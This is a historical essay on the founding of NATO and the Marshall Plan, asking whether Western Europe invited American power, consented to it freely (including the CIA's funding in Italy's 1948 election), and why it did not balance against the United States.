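By the winter both sides wanted a treaty, but they disagreed over the terms of Article 5. The December draft would have committed each member to take the "military or other action" that might be necessary. Leading senators objected to the word "military" because they thought it might take away Congress's right to decide on war. European ambassadors replied that the promise would be worth little without it. Dean Acheson, who succeeded Marshall in January 1949, had to satisfy both groups. According to the N.Z. Press Association report *U.S. Undertakings in Atlantic Pact* of 19 February, he assured the ambassadors that the United States would sign a pact "with teeth in it". The final text dropped "military" but added the words "including the use of armed force", and the United States kept the right to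 decide on war.

### An American commander

The treaty promised no American troops and no American commander. Foot argues that in 1949 the Truman administration still wanted the Europeans to hold the front line themselves. The United States would support them with its atomic bombers and its capacity to mobilise, and Washington had provisionally picked 1952 as the year it could start cutting its commitments.

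North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 upset this plan. European governments feared a similar invasion in divided Germany, and they wanted more American divisions and an American general in command of NATO's forces, partly because the United States could hardly stay out of a war in which its own soldiers were among the first to fight. In September Acheson agreed in principle, but in return he wanted the allies to accept West German units. The French, who had been asking for American protection for years, would not accept a German army. NATO's members put off the hardest part of that question, and in December they asked Truman to appoint General Dwight Eisenhower as supreme commander. Truman sent four more divisions the following year. As Foot notes, this was much the same automatic involvement the administration had resisted in 1949.

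### Countries that did not fit the pattern

Britain, France and the Benelux countries did most of the asking. Elsewhere the wishes of governments and the response they got were more varied.

| Country | What its government wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | American protection, but no foreign bases in peacetime | Joined in 1949 and kept foreign bases out |
| Denmark | A Scandinavian pact, or an Atlantic one if that failed | Joined in 1949 and later declined to host allied forces at home in peacetime |
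| Iceland | Protection without an army of its own or foreign troops in peacetime | Joined in 1949, then let American forces in under a 1951 agreement |
| Sweden | Neutrality | Stayed out |
| Ireland | An end to the island's partition | Refused to join while partition lasted |
| Portugal | Closer ties with the West, preferably with Spain included | Joined in 1949 after American persuasion |
| Italy | Membership, after some hesitation | Joined in 1949 with strong French support |
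| Greece and Turkey | A guarantee or full membership | Met with refusals until the allies admitted them in 1952 |
| Spain | Aid and an end to its isolation | Got neither Marshall Plan aid nor NATO membership, but made its own deal with Washington in 1953 |

In May 1948 Sweden proposed a defence pact with Norway and Denmark. Norway wanted the pact linked to the Western powers, Sweden wanted it to be neutral, and the talks failed in January 1949. Denmark had worked hard to keep the talks going. Danish scholars whom Folly cites think Denmark saw nearby Sweden as a likelier protector than the distant United States. The Americans made the Swedish plan less attractive by letting it be known that their allies would get weapons before any neutral bloc. Even so, Folly reports that historians generally agree that domestic politics, geography and tradition decided the outcome more than foreign pressure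 did.

The British military was not eager to have the Scandinavians in the alliance, though some Norwegians assumed that everyone in London wanted them. The chiefs of staff would have accepted a neutral Scandinavia because they feared having to defend it with forces they did not have.

The United States took the initiative with Ireland and Portugal. In a telegram of 1 January 1949, printed in the collection *Negotiation and signature of the North Atlantic Treaty*, the British ambassador told Bevin that the State Department planned to sound out the Irish government about joining the treaty and, if Bevin agreed, the Portuguese government too. Portugal owned the Azores, where aircraft crossing the Atlantic could refuel. Its dictator, António Salazar, had doubts about the treaty, and The Foreign Service Journal (2024) credits Theodore Achilles, the head of the State Department's Western European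 division, with helping to overcome them.

Greece and Turkey were keener on NATO than several of its founding members. In early 1949 the most they could hope for was a public declaration of concern for their security. According to a State Department paper from that March, both wanted only the major powers to issue it, presumably because they thought an American promise was worth more than one from a dozen countries. Turkey asked for full membership in 1950, but the allies offered it only a part in military planning.

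Spain was excluded, supposedly on principle. Bevin's March 1948 list of possible members included Spain only "when it has a democratic regime", but it included Portugal, which was also a dictatorship, without that condition. Spain joined NATO in 1982, some years after the death of its dictator, Francisco Franco.

Asking was therefore not enough to get a country into the alliance, and the Americans sometimes courted countries that had not asked. But governments outside occupied Germany could refuse. Ireland and Sweden both did, and nobody forced them to join.

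### Whether the invitations caused the American commitment

Lundestad accepted that the United States had its own motives and could have refused, so how much difference the invitations made remains an open question. American Foreign Relations' *North Atlantic Treaty Organization* claims that without strenuous European persuasion American involvement "might never have come about", but it also accepts that keeping Western Europe democratic was very much in the American interest.

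It is hard to believe that European requests brought about the Marshall Plan, given how badly Washington needed a solution in Germany. It is more plausible that they brought about the Atlantic alliance, but the exchanges of early 1948 only partly support this. Bevin asked for American military backing every month from December 1947 to March 1948, and got a clear yes only in March. His later requests were more specific and mentioned Norway, but it seems unlikely that the wording alone changed Marshall's mind.

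Foot's explanation is that Kennan had left on a mission to Tokyo, so Marshall was hearing mostly from Hickerson, and that the American public had become readier for strong measures since the events in Prague. He writes that it is "no exaggeration" to say that these two things together produced the North Atlantic Treaty. That probably is an exaggeration, because Marshall's reply, as Foot himself stresses, committed the United States only to talks. The treaty took another year, and Kennan was back long before it was finished and could still argue his case. The shift in public opinion is a better explanation than Kennan's absence, and the Czech communists did more to cause it than Bevin did.

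Another possibility is that the Europeans had by then met Washington's condition. When Marshall answered on 12 March, the five Brussels powers were days away from signing their treaty, and Lovett had been telling the British for weeks that American help depended on this kind of effort. If meeting that condition was what counted, European action did matter, but the Europeans were following instructions as well as issuing an invitation.

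The European requests probably brought forward a formal American commitment by a year or two, and made it a treaty when it might otherwise have been a declaration. Without them, the United States would still have had troops in Germany. Marshall wrote to Kennan on 25 February that the occupation might last indefinitely, and that this already gave France a long-term guarantee. Kennan's approach would probably have led to presidential statements of support and perhaps some weapons. Hickerson and Achilles wanted a treaty, but they would have had trouble persuading the Senate to make promises to governments that had not asked for any. After the invasion of South Korea, Washington might well have sent more forces to Europe anyway.

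The Europeans had less influence on the kind of treaty it was. In January 1948 Bevin wanted a private understanding between London and Washington, but he got a public treaty among twelve countries, which was much closer to Hickerson's preference. Foot concludes that the Europeans had "a certain, but never decisive" influence on American policy towards them. That seems fair for the treaty, but it may understate their influence in 1950, when the allies got American troops in the front line after Washington had spent two years trying to avoid this.

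The best evidence for Lundestad's argument is that some American officials hoped for a Western Europe that would not need them. Hickerson told Inverchapel in January 1948 that he envisaged a European organisation strong enough to say no to both the Soviet Union and the United States. Foot also finds that American planners wanted military bases and hoped to keep some leverage over the allies after Marshall Plan aid ended, so their motives were not purely generous. But Britain, France and the Benelux countries showed little interest in being able to say no to Washington, and worked to involve it more deeply. Bevin had told the Cabinet that American backing would help Britain and its neighbours become the equal of the United States. Less than three years later, he and his fellow ministers asked for an American general to command their armies.

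## Whether Western Europeans freely consented

The diplomatic record shows that several European governments wanted American money and protection, but not whether their voters did or whether the governments could have managed without American help. People sometimes ask for something because they are desperate or someone has misled them, and few would call that free consent.

### The conditions of valid consent

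In medicine and law, consent to an operation is valid if the person giving it is entitled to decide, has not been forced, has been told the risks, and can still back out. A neighbour, for example, cannot consent on the patient's behalf. Much the same conditions apply when a country accepts a dominant ally. Someone entitled to speak for the country must agree, without duress and with adequate knowledge, and the country must have some way to withdraw later.

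The law of treaties sets a lower standard for consent. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a state can disown a treaty if the other side deceived it, bribed or coerced its negotiator, or threatened it with illegal force. Some governments wanted to add economic pressure to this list, which would have put many treaties between rich and poor states in doubt, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. The convention did not exist in the 1940s, but by its standard the Marshall Plan agreements and the North Atlantic Treaty were almost certainly valid. How far Europeans consented in the fuller, moral sense varies by country.

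### Parliaments, polls and Communist voters

Voters had elected most of the governments that invited the United States in, but not for that purpose. The British election of 1945 was mainly about jobs and housing, and Bevin made his first requests for an alliance in secret. Parliaments did vote on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949.

| Parliament | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Commons) | 333 | 6 | 2% |
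| Norway | 130 | 13 | 9% |
| Denmark | 119 | 23 | 16% |
| Iceland | 37 | 13 | 26% |
| France (National Assembly) | 395 | 189 | 32% |
| Italy (Chamber of Deputies) | 323 | 160 | 33% |

The Portuguese never validly consented to anything their dictator signed. The North Atlantic Treaty also covered the "Algerian departments of France", where most of the population was Muslim and had far less than an equal vote.

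Lundestad used opinion polls to argue that Western Europeans broadly agreed with their governments. The British had not always trusted American intentions. A wartime report on public opinion, reproduced in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, found that most people expected the United States to cooperate with Britain after the war, but a substantial minority thought it would bid for world leadership. The share of Britons who thought the United States wanted to dominate the world fell from 22 percent in 1947 to 4 percent by 1950.

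In the American zone of Germany, 63 percent of respondents said in October 1947 that they trusted the United States to treat Germany fairly. By comparison, 45 percent trusted Britain, 4 percent trusted France and zero percent trusted the Soviet Union. The French were more suspicious of American motives. When pollsters asked them in 1947 why the Americans had offered Marshall aid, nearly half answered that the United States needed foreign markets, and fewer than one in five thought it sincerely wanted to help.

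Norway held a general election in October 1949, six months after signing the North Atlantic Treaty, which gave voters a chance to punish the politicians who had taken them into the alliance. The governing Labour Party increased its majority. The Communists, who had cast nearly all the votes against the treaty in parliament, lost all eleven of their seats.

Lundestad warned against relying too heavily on the polls. Pollsters in different countries asked different questions, so their results can't be used to compare French and German opinion. The American military government ran the surveys in its own zone, and some Germans may have told it what they thought it wanted to hear. People can also trust a country to be fair without wanting its army to stay. The steep fall in the British figures came while Marshall aid was arriving and the alliance was taking shape. This suggests that Britons were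 content with what their government had arranged, but it is poor evidence that they had wanted it beforehand.

The main evidence against consent is the support for the French and Italian Communist parties, which both opposed the Marshall Plan and NATO. The French party won more than a quarter of the vote in November 1946 and June 1951, and was the largest party in the country both times. In Italy, an alliance of Communists and Socialists won 31 percent in 1948. But in Britain, the Communists won well under 1 percent in 1950.

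Many people voted Communist because they admired the party's record in the wartime Resistance or wanted higher wages, not because they opposed the United States. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) cites research by Fontana, Nannicini and Tabellini, which found that a longer Nazi occupation led to higher Communist support in Italy after the war. But some French Gaullists and neutralists disliked American power without voting Communist, so the Communist vote can understate opposition as well as overstate it. A fair guess is that between a quarter and a third of French and Italian voters did not consent to the alliance. Democracies routinely bind minorities of this size, but usually on questions that the next parliament can reopen.

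### How badly Europe needed the aid

Being in need does not by itself put a person under duress. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. A threat makes people worse off than they would be in the normal course of events if they refuse, whereas an offer makes them better off if they accept. A baker who sells bread to a starving man at the usual price is making an offer, even though the man can hardly say no. It may no longer be just an offer if the baker helped to ruin the man's crops.

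Marshall aid was mostly an offer in this sense, since a country that refused it would have gone without American grants. But the United States bore some responsibility for Europe's need, because it had ended Lend-Lease abruptly and joined in restricting German industry. Still, Germany had started the war that caused most of the damage, and its neighbours, especially France, wanted the limits on German industry more than Washington did.

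Need still affects how much an agreement counts as consent. If Europeans would have starved without the aid, their acceptance of it is little evidence of what they thought of American leadership. Economic historians disagree about how close Europe came to starvation.

In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984), Alan Milward disputed early accounts of the Marshall Plan as the rescue of a continent on the point of collapse. He argued that recovery was well under way before Marshall aid arrived, and that the payments crisis of 1947 was partly a result of the recovery's success. Governments had started ambitious investment programmes and were buying American machinery faster than they could earn dollars. Without American grants, they could have kept buying the machinery by importing less food and fewer consumer goods, which would have meant some more years of hardship for Europeans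 but not a collapse.

Simple arithmetic supports Milward on the direct effect of the money. If the recipients had invested all of the aid, about 2.5 percent of their income a year, and earned a 15 percent return, each year's aid would have raised output by slightly under 0.4 percent, and four years of aid by about 1.5 percent. Western European output grew by about a third between 1947 and 1951. This calculation probably understates the benefit because it leaves out the bottlenecks that aid relieved, but such bottlenecks would have to have been very common to account for the difference.

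Eichengreen and Uzan (1992) compared countries and found that the Marshall Plan contributed substantially to recovery, but very little of that contribution came from paying for investment, imports or repairs. In their view, Europe was suffering from a "marketing crisis" in which producers hoarded goods because they feared inflation and political upheaval and had little to buy in the shops. Aid helped to end the hoarding by making it easier for governments to stabilise their currencies and free prices.

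Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen developed this argument in 1993, when they called the Marshall Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, the modern term for lending to a government on condition that it reforms its economy. After the war, workers, employers and farmers each tried to push the costs of reconstruction onto the others. A government that balanced its budget and lifted price controls made some of them poorer for a while, and risked strikes or electoral defeat. American grants reduced the costs they were fighting over, so workers could accept modest wages and employers could invest, each with some confidence that the other would keep to the bargain. The aid also backed the European Payments Union of 1950, which, as Ritschl describes, gave its members overdrafts so that they could trade more freely with one another.

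The disagreement matters for consent. If Milward is right, Western European governments had a tolerable alternative and turned it down, so they agreed fairly freely. On DeLong and Eichengreen's account, a refusal would have harmed the economy less than it harmed the politicians in office. Centrist ministers in Paris and Rome could well have lost power without the aid, so they had a strong personal reason to accept it, and their wishes may not have been those of their countries.

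Both arguments rest on comparing a dozen or so countries that differed in many ways besides the aid they received. Recent studies of Italy avoid this problem by looking within one country. Italy received about $12 billion at 2010 prices, or 2.3 percent of national income a year. Roughly three-quarters of it went to 14,912 public works projects, and Bianchi and Giorcelli matched them all with data on farms, firms and jobs in 91 provinces.

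Bianchi and Giorcelli could not just check whether the provinces with the most aid grew fastest, because American officials might have sent money to the places with the best prospects. Instead, they compared provinces that received different amounts of aid because of wartime bombing. After Italy surrendered in September 1943, the Allied and German armies fought their way up the peninsula, and Allied aircraft bombed roads and railways near the fighting. Where the bombs fell depended on the battles and had little to do with how prosperous a province had been. Heavily bombed provinces later got more reconstruction money. An extra 1,681 tons of bombs (one standard deviation) was associated with about 22 percent more.

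Provinces that received more aid did considerably better. Production of major crops rose by between 10 and 20 percent, and production of highly perishable fruit tripled, perhaps because new roads got it to market before it spoiled. Aid had no clear effect on the production of nuts, which keep for months. An additional $29 million in grants, on top of the provincial average of $79 million, led to about 62 percent more workers in each industry.

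The timing of the growth counts against the possibility that the bombing affected it in some other way, for instance by leaving badly damaged places with more catching up to do. Heavily and lightly bombed provinces still had similar numbers of industrial firms and workers in 1951, but differed clearly by 1961. This gap peaked in 1971 and then shrank. Farm output rose only after the first large transport projects were finished. The effect on the number of firms is less secure, because it gets smaller once the calculation allows for the Italian government's own spending.

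*It's not about the money* (Martinez, 2024) compares three kinds of American loan that Italian firms used to buy advanced machinery between 1947 and 1952. Loans in lire, which let firms adjust their orders, improved performance most. Loans from the Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, raised long-run profits, but by less. Marshall Plan loans in dollars came with long delays and did not benefit the firms. Martinez concludes that getting the right goods on time mattered more than getting foreign aid as such.

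These studies make it hard to believe that Marshall aid was economically trivial, at least in Italy. Seventy percent of Italian roads had been damaged, and rebuilding had hardly begun before the plan. However, most of the benefits appeared after 1952, so they are little evidence of how desperate Italians were when they accepted the aid. The comparison between provinces also cannot measure effects that every province shared, such as calmer fears about the currency.

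Whether Western European governments acted under duress depends more on what people believed in 1947 than on what economists have worked out since. Ministers thought they were facing a breakdown, though some may have exaggerated the danger to get more money from Congress. According to *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-52*, the German public still credited the plan with the country's postwar boom decades later, while an influential group of German economic historians rejected this view. On balance, Western European governments were under heavy pressure from circumstances and moderate pressure from Washington. They could have refused, but most of their citizens would have been poorer for several years.

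### What voters knew

Europeans knew the main facts about the Marshall Plan. Newspapers reported the sums, parliaments debated the agreements, and Communists denounced the conditions. They knew less about military questions. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the British government let the United States station sixty B-29 bombers in England. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, although these sixty could not carry such bombs. Parliament did not vote on this, and for some years Britain had no clear public assurance that it would have a say before the Americans launched an atomic attack from British soil. There is reason to doubt that the British public knew enough to consent to this arrangement.

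Still, secrecy about defence is common even among equals. Secretly paying the politicians people are voting for is a much more serious problem, and this happened in Italy.

### The Italian election of 1948

The Italian Communists had been in government since 1944, as part of a broad coalition. In the June 1946 election they won 19 percent of the vote, the Socialists 21 percent, and the Christian Democrats, the Catholic party led by Alcide De Gasperi, 35 percent. Blum points out in *Italy, 1947-1948*, a polemic against the American campaign, that the Communists and Socialists together had beaten the Christian Democrats.

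In May 1947 De Gasperi broke up Italy's coalition and formed a government without the Communists and Socialists. Communist ministers had lost their posts in France earlier the same month. American officials had made it clear to both governments that they would welcome this, and De Gasperi knew that it would make loans easier to get. He also had domestic reasons, since the coalition could not agree on how to stop inflation and Catholic voters were drifting to parties further right. In France the Communist ministers had voted against their own government's wage policy. Historians have found plenty of American encouragement in both cases, but no order. The Communists had entered government with millions of votes behind them, so their removal narrowed the range of people whose agreement counted, although they kept their seats in parliament and could fight the next election.

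That election took place on 18 April 1948, less than two months after the communist takeover in Prague. The Communists and Socialists ran on a joint list, the Popular Democratic Front, and many observers thought it might win. The United States intervened on a large scale, much of it openly. Marshall said in March that a country that voted the Communists into power could expect no more American aid. Washington, London and Paris proposed returning the disputed city of Trieste to Italy. The Justice Department announced that it would bar immigrants with communist allegiances, a serious matter in a country from which so many people emigrated. Thousands of Italian-Americans wrote home to urge their relatives to vote against the left.

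Meanwhile the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), then less than a year old, was paying for the campaigns of the Christian Democrats and three smaller parties. Mark Wyatt, one of the officers involved, described the operation in an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He and his colleagues, who had no training in covert action, handed over bags of cash for posters, pamphlets and other expenses. They chose politicians who could keep a secret and coached them on what to say if asked how they could afford so much propaganda. Even the American ambassador did not know, because Marshall had decided not to tell him.

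According to Ciao America Magazine's *Vintage election meddling*, the CIA has admitted to giving about $1 million to the centre parties, and the Soviet Union sent bags of money to its own side. Wyatt thought the CIA's operation had succeeded. Elsewhere in the National Security Archive interview, he said that it continued long afterwards and that he was posted to Italy in the 1960s.

The Americans also funded trade unions. In 1947 and 1948 the largest union federations in France and Italy, both under Communist leadership, split. The American Federation of Labor, and later the CIA, gave money to the breakaway unions. Some of the CIA's money came from the Marshall Plan, through the American 5 percent of the counterpart funds, as Sallie Pisani relates in *The CIA and the Marshall Plan* (1991). European taxpayers and importers therefore helped pay for political operations that their own journalists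 knew nothing about.

In Italy's 1948 election, the Christian Democrats won 48.5 percent of the vote and an absolute majority of seats. The Popular Democratic Front won 31 percent. More than nine in ten eligible Italians voted.

How much American intervention contributed to this result is uncertain. The Christian Democrats finished about 4.6 million votes ahead, so some 2.3 million people would have had to switch sides for the Front to come first. One million dollars comes to about 43 cents for each of them, which seems too little to have changed that many votes, even at 1948 prices. Marshall's threat to stop the aid probably changed more votes than the cash did.

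Most of the Christian Democrats' thirteen-point gain in 1948 must have come from smaller parties of the centre and right, because the left as a whole had lost less than two points since 1946. The Communists and Socialists had won nearly 40 percent between them that year. In 1947 a group of Socialists under Giuseppe Saragat left their party because they opposed its alliance with the Communists, and in 1948 they won 7 percent on their own, while the Front won 31 percent. The smaller parties' supporters were already against communism and now rallied behind the party most likely to beat it. The Americans may have frightened these voters into rallying, but did not have to change their minds about the Communists. The weak point in this argument is Saragat's party, which was one of the four that received American money and might have done worse without it.

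Italians also heard anti-communist appeals from within Italy. The Catholic Church campaigned from the pulpit and organised volunteers in thousands of parishes. It had its own reasons for alarm, having watched communist governments put pressure on the clergy in Eastern Europe. Even *1947-1948, Italy*, published by COAT, a Canadian peace group that condemns the American operation, says that the Vatican shared Washington's fears and enthusiastically fed them. Wyatt credited Italians with the best of the propaganda, including cartoons that depicted Stalin as a clown.

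The next election, in 1953, suggests that money had limited influence. The Christian Democrats lost almost two million votes and the Communists gained ground. Wyatt concluded that cash just before polling day was not enough and that friendly parties needed steady support between elections. A simpler explanation is that Italians were less afraid in 1953 than in the spring of 1948. Giorcelli and Bianchi (2021), in an early draft of their study, noted that provinces with more reconstruction aid gave the Christian Democrats a larger share of the vote after the Marshall Plan. If that finding holds up, voters were partly rewarding the party for roads and jobs, as voters ordinarily do.

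American intervention therefore probably enlarged a victory that the Christian Democrats would have won anyway. The Italians' consent was still flawed, because voters did not know about the CIA's secret payments and could not take them into account. Those who heard Marshall's threat could at least consider it, and might have decided that American aid was worth more than a left-wing government. If the payments had been exposed in April 1948, some Christian Democrat voters would surely have been angry enough to stay at home or vote for someone else, and the CIA's care in hiding the money suggests that it thought so too.

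It is also unclear whether Italians could have said no. In March 1948 George Kennan cabled Washington to ask whether the Italian government might do better to ban the Communist Party before the election. He expected a ban to cause a civil war, which would give the United States grounds to reoccupy the airfields at Foggia. His superiors did not take up the idea. Wyatt remembered prominent Italian-Americans telling him that a Communist victory would bring a coup d'état, and said that the CIA did all it could to discourage such talk. A left-wing government might have taken office peacefully, but its voters could not count on that. Italy later had the same formal right to withdraw from NATO as every other member, but that right means less if the leading ally secretly finances the parties that want to stay.

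In *The Transatlantic Century*, Nolan (2012) accepts that the American empire in Western Europe rested largely on invitation, but adds that the United States also used "pressure, threats, and covert intervention when necessary". This summary of the whole period fits Italy better than Lundestad's does, though the United States rarely needed such methods in Britain and Norway.

### Gramsci on consent as a product of power

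The argument so far has assumed that what people want is their own affair if nobody bribes, threatens or deceives them. Antonio Gramsci, a leader of the Italian Communist Party, questioned that assumption in the notebooks he wrote in Mussolini's prisons between 1929 and 1935. An Italian publisher began publishing them in 1948, the year of the election.

Gramsci wanted to know why workers in Western Europe had not followed the Russians into revolution. He thought that a ruling class seldom governs by force alone. It also shapes schools, churches, newspapers and everyday ideas about what is normal, until other people see its interests as the general interest and sincerely consent to its rule. Gramsci called this "hegemony", a stronger sense of the word than leadership among self-governing states. The ruling class keeps force in reserve for when consent fails. On his account, it must also make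 real concessions to keep its position, so people do get something for their consent.

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Cox extended this account to relations between states. Applied to the Marshall Plan, it runs roughly as follows. American officials believed that rising productivity would let workers and owners both grow richer without fighting over who owned the factories, an outlook Charles Maier called the "politics of productivity". The Marshall Plan paid for films, exhibitions and factory tours that promoted this outlook, and the aid strengthened the politicians and union leaders who agreed with it. Within a few years many Europeans had come to see growth as the purpose of politics and to regard those who disagreed as cranks or Soviet agents. When pollsters then asked them about the United States, they gave friendly answers, but according to this theory those answers cannot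 justify American power because it had helped to produce them.

The theory is partly right, since the CIA subsidized friendly unions and newspapers to shape opinion without revealing its role. It works less well as a general account of Western Europe, because some opposition to Communism there long predated American subsidies. British Labour leaders had been fighting Communists inside their own unions since the 1920s, and Norwegian Social Democrats had similar quarrels between the wars. Germans who had fled from the Red Army in 1945 did not depend on films for their opinion of it, and the reports of a Communist coup in Prague in 1948 were true.

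Europeans were also selective about what they took from the United States. Nolan finds that American influence was strongest in consumer goods and popular culture, limited in political and intellectual life, and scarcely present in social policy. If Washington had been manufacturing European opinion, Europeans would probably have been less enthusiastic about public health care and nationalised railways. A follower of Gramsci could answer that hegemony depends on concessions like these. That may be so, but if both agreement and disagreement with the Americans confirm the theory, no poll or election could count against it.

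The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a more usable test. He held that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. One way to check is to ask whether people would still accept the power if they understood how they had come to accept it. Most British and Norwegian supporters of the alliance very likely would have, because they could trace their reasons to events that Washington had not arranged. It is harder to say whether Italians who read newspapers secretly funded with American money would have.

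In the mid-1970s, congressional investigations and press leaks revealed to Italians much of the CIA's funding of their political parties. The Christian Democrats still came first in the election of June 1976, with 39 percent, though the Communists had their best result ever at 34 percent. Just before the vote, the Communist leader Enrico Berlinguer told the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he felt safer inside NATO. The CIA had surely not paid him to say this, but he was courting moderate voters and had good reason to fear Soviet interference in his party, so he may not have been entirely candid. His remark is also weak evidence of whether Italians had consented freely in 1948, since many of the voters of 1976 had been children then or not yet born.

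## Why Western Europe did not ally against the United States

A country can welcome a stronger ally and still take precautions against it. The governments that took Marshall aid could also have formed a bloc to keep the United States in check. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, hoped for a time to lead one, but it never emerged. Western Europeans may have liked American leadership, but they also had reasons not to resist it that had little to do with an invitation: the United States was an ocean away, it protected them from the Soviet Union, and it was so strong that resistance may have looked pointless.

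### Forms of balancing

A state balances when it tries to offset the power of another state that might dominate it. In *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the American think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, where a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, where it finds allies. The Soviet Union balanced internally against the United States by building an atomic bomb, and France and Russia balanced externally against Germany by forming an alliance in the early 1890s.

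Governments usually take such steps because they fear an attack. The American political scientist Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), describes two milder responses to a dominant power. In soft balancing, states use diplomacy, international law and international institutions to obstruct it. Mexico, Colombia, Venezuela and Panama did something like this in 1983, when they sponsored peace talks in Central America partly to head off American intervention. In leash-slipping, a state does not expect its dominant ally to invade, but builds up its own forces so that it can act independently of that ally. Britain built its atomic bomb partly for this reason. Clement Attlee, the prime minister who approved it, later said of the Americans, "We couldn't allow ourselves to be wholly in their hands."

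A state "bandwagons" when it sides with the stronger party. The political scientist Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), treated this mainly as giving in to a threat. Finland came close to it in 1948, when it signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), argued that states more often do it in the hope of gain. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had almost won and Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils.

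Western Europe's choice can be called bandwagoning or balancing, depending on the definition. It sided with the richer superpower and received money for its recovery, which looks like bandwagoning for profit. It also sided against the superpower it feared more, which Walt would call balancing.

### Power or threat

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that states balance against power. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. A state cannot know what a much stronger one will do in ten years, even if the stronger state's present leaders are friendly, so it is safer to help keep the strongest state in check than to trust it. Waltz concluded that weaker states, if they are free to choose, "flock to the weaker side".

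In 1947 the Soviet Union was the weaker side. It had a large army, but the war had destroyed much of its industry. By Waltz's rule, Britain and France should have leaned towards Moscow. Waltz could answer that the two superpowers were already balancing each other, so it mattered little which one the smaller states joined. With that answer, the theory still accounts for how the superpowers behaved, but it does not explain why Western Europe chose the stronger one.

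Walt proposed that states balance against threats. A state is more threatening the stronger it is overall, the nearer it is, the better it can attack, and the more aggressive its intentions appear. Seen from Paris in the summer of 1948, the two superpowers compared roughly as follows.

| Source of threat | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total strength | By far the largest economy, and the only atomic bombs | A much smaller economy, badly damaged by the war |
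| Nearness | An ocean away, with a modest garrison in Germany | Troops about 200 kilometres from the Rhine |
| Ability to attack | Long-range bombers, but few troops ready to fight in Europe | A large army that could march west |
| Apparent intentions | Had brought most of its soldiers home and was sending aid | Had backed communist takeovers in Eastern Europe and was blockading West Berlin |

The Soviet Union looked more dangerous on every count but the first, so Walt's theory predicts Western Europe's choice. Layne points out that every state that tried to dominate Europe after 1648 met a coalition, but these states were both powerful and aggressive, so it is hard to tell which quality provoked the coalitions. The postwar case is useful because the most powerful state in 1948, the United States, was not the most threatening one, and Western Europeans allied with it against the Soviet Union.

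This success can make Walt's theory look stronger than it is, because a historian who already knows which alliances formed can nearly always find a threat to explain them, particularly since "apparent intentions" are a matter of judgment. That is less of a concern here because records show that Norway's government was already worried about Soviet pressure a year before the Atlantic alliance formed.

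Layne also objects that when there is only one great power, other states should judge it by what it can do and ignore its assurances. A state that misjudges a rival's intentions can still organise a coalition if several states are about equally strong, but the same mistake could be fatal if the rival is far ahead of the rest. Walt himself concedes that the strongest state is "always a potential threat to the rest". Layne's objection has little force for the 1940s, when the Soviet Union could still check the United States, but it suggests that Western Europe's attitude should have changed once the Soviet Union was gone.

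### Land powers and sea powers

If nearness and the ability to attack matter as much as Walt thought, states should fear an overseas power with a large navy less than a neighbour with a large army. Levy and Thompson (2010) tested this idea in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, using five centuries of great-power alliances. They asked whether the powers formed more coalitions against the leading state as its lead grew, and they analysed land and sea power separately.

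Measuring sea power over such a long period is difficult because warships changed so much. Thompson and the political scientist George Modelski had earlier compiled counts of the world's main navies. Janžekovič (2024) explains in *The Balance of Sea Power in the Early Modern Era (1648–1713)* that until 1655 they counted every ship with guns. They then raised the minimum to more than 30 guns until 1670, more than 40 until 1690 and more than 50 from then on, because smaller ships could no longer survive in a line of battle. To take an invented example, if the great powers had 300 such ships between them and the Dutch had 120, the Dutch share would be 40 percent. A high share for one state means that sea power is concentrated.

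On land, the record looks much as Waltz would expect. Levy and Thompson reported in an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), that great powers regularly balanced against a land power that came close to dominating Europe, though not against weaker leading powers. At sea, by contrast, they found that when one state had a larger share of naval power, other states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against it, and more and larger alliances with it.

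The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes at length Levy and Thompson's argument that armies threaten other states more than navies do. An army can cross a border, occupy territory, remove a government and impose a new social system. A navy cannot do this alone, and states with large navies have usually kept small armies. The Netherlands in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth built their fleets chiefly to protect trade. Other states often resented the terms of that trade, but they feared invasion much more. They also had reasons to side with the sea power, which could help them against a threatening neighbour, give them access to its markets, or let them share in a victory.

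This describes what the United States offered Western Europe quite well. But there are several difficulties, starting with the historical record. Janžekovič shows that England, France and the Dutch Republic compared their fleets ship by ship between 1648 and 1713, and that their alliance treaties recognised a balance of sea power. England and France attacked the Dutch together in 1672, and France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain between 1778 and 1783. These cases are consistent with Levy and Thompson's 2010 claim, which is only that coalitions against sea powers were much less frequent than those against land powers. But they show that distance does not guarantee that a power will avoid such a coalition, especially if its rivals have navies.

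A count of alliances also leaves out internal balancing, such as the battle fleet that Germany built against Britain from 1898. If states tend to answer sea powers by building ships and land powers by finding allies, the alliance data will overstate how much more often states balance against land powers.

The most serious difficulty for the explanation from distance is Layne's objection that American power in Europe has long been onshore, in the form of bases and soldiers. The allies asked for this in 1950, when they wanted American divisions in the front line. If distance had been the main reason they tolerated the United States, they would hardly have tried so hard to reduce it. Distance may still have helped in another way. The Europeans worried that a country across the Atlantic would eventually leave, but this also meant they had little reason to fear annexation.

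### The common enemy

Western Europe was already balancing against the Soviet Union, which makes the absence of balancing against the United States less surprising. NATO was a very large balancing coalition, and Western Europeans needed the United States in it. A coalition against Washington would have driven away their strongest protector and left them to face the Soviet army alone.

Western European governments, the French in particular, still wanted protection from a German revival as well as from the Soviet Union, and the United States was useful against both.

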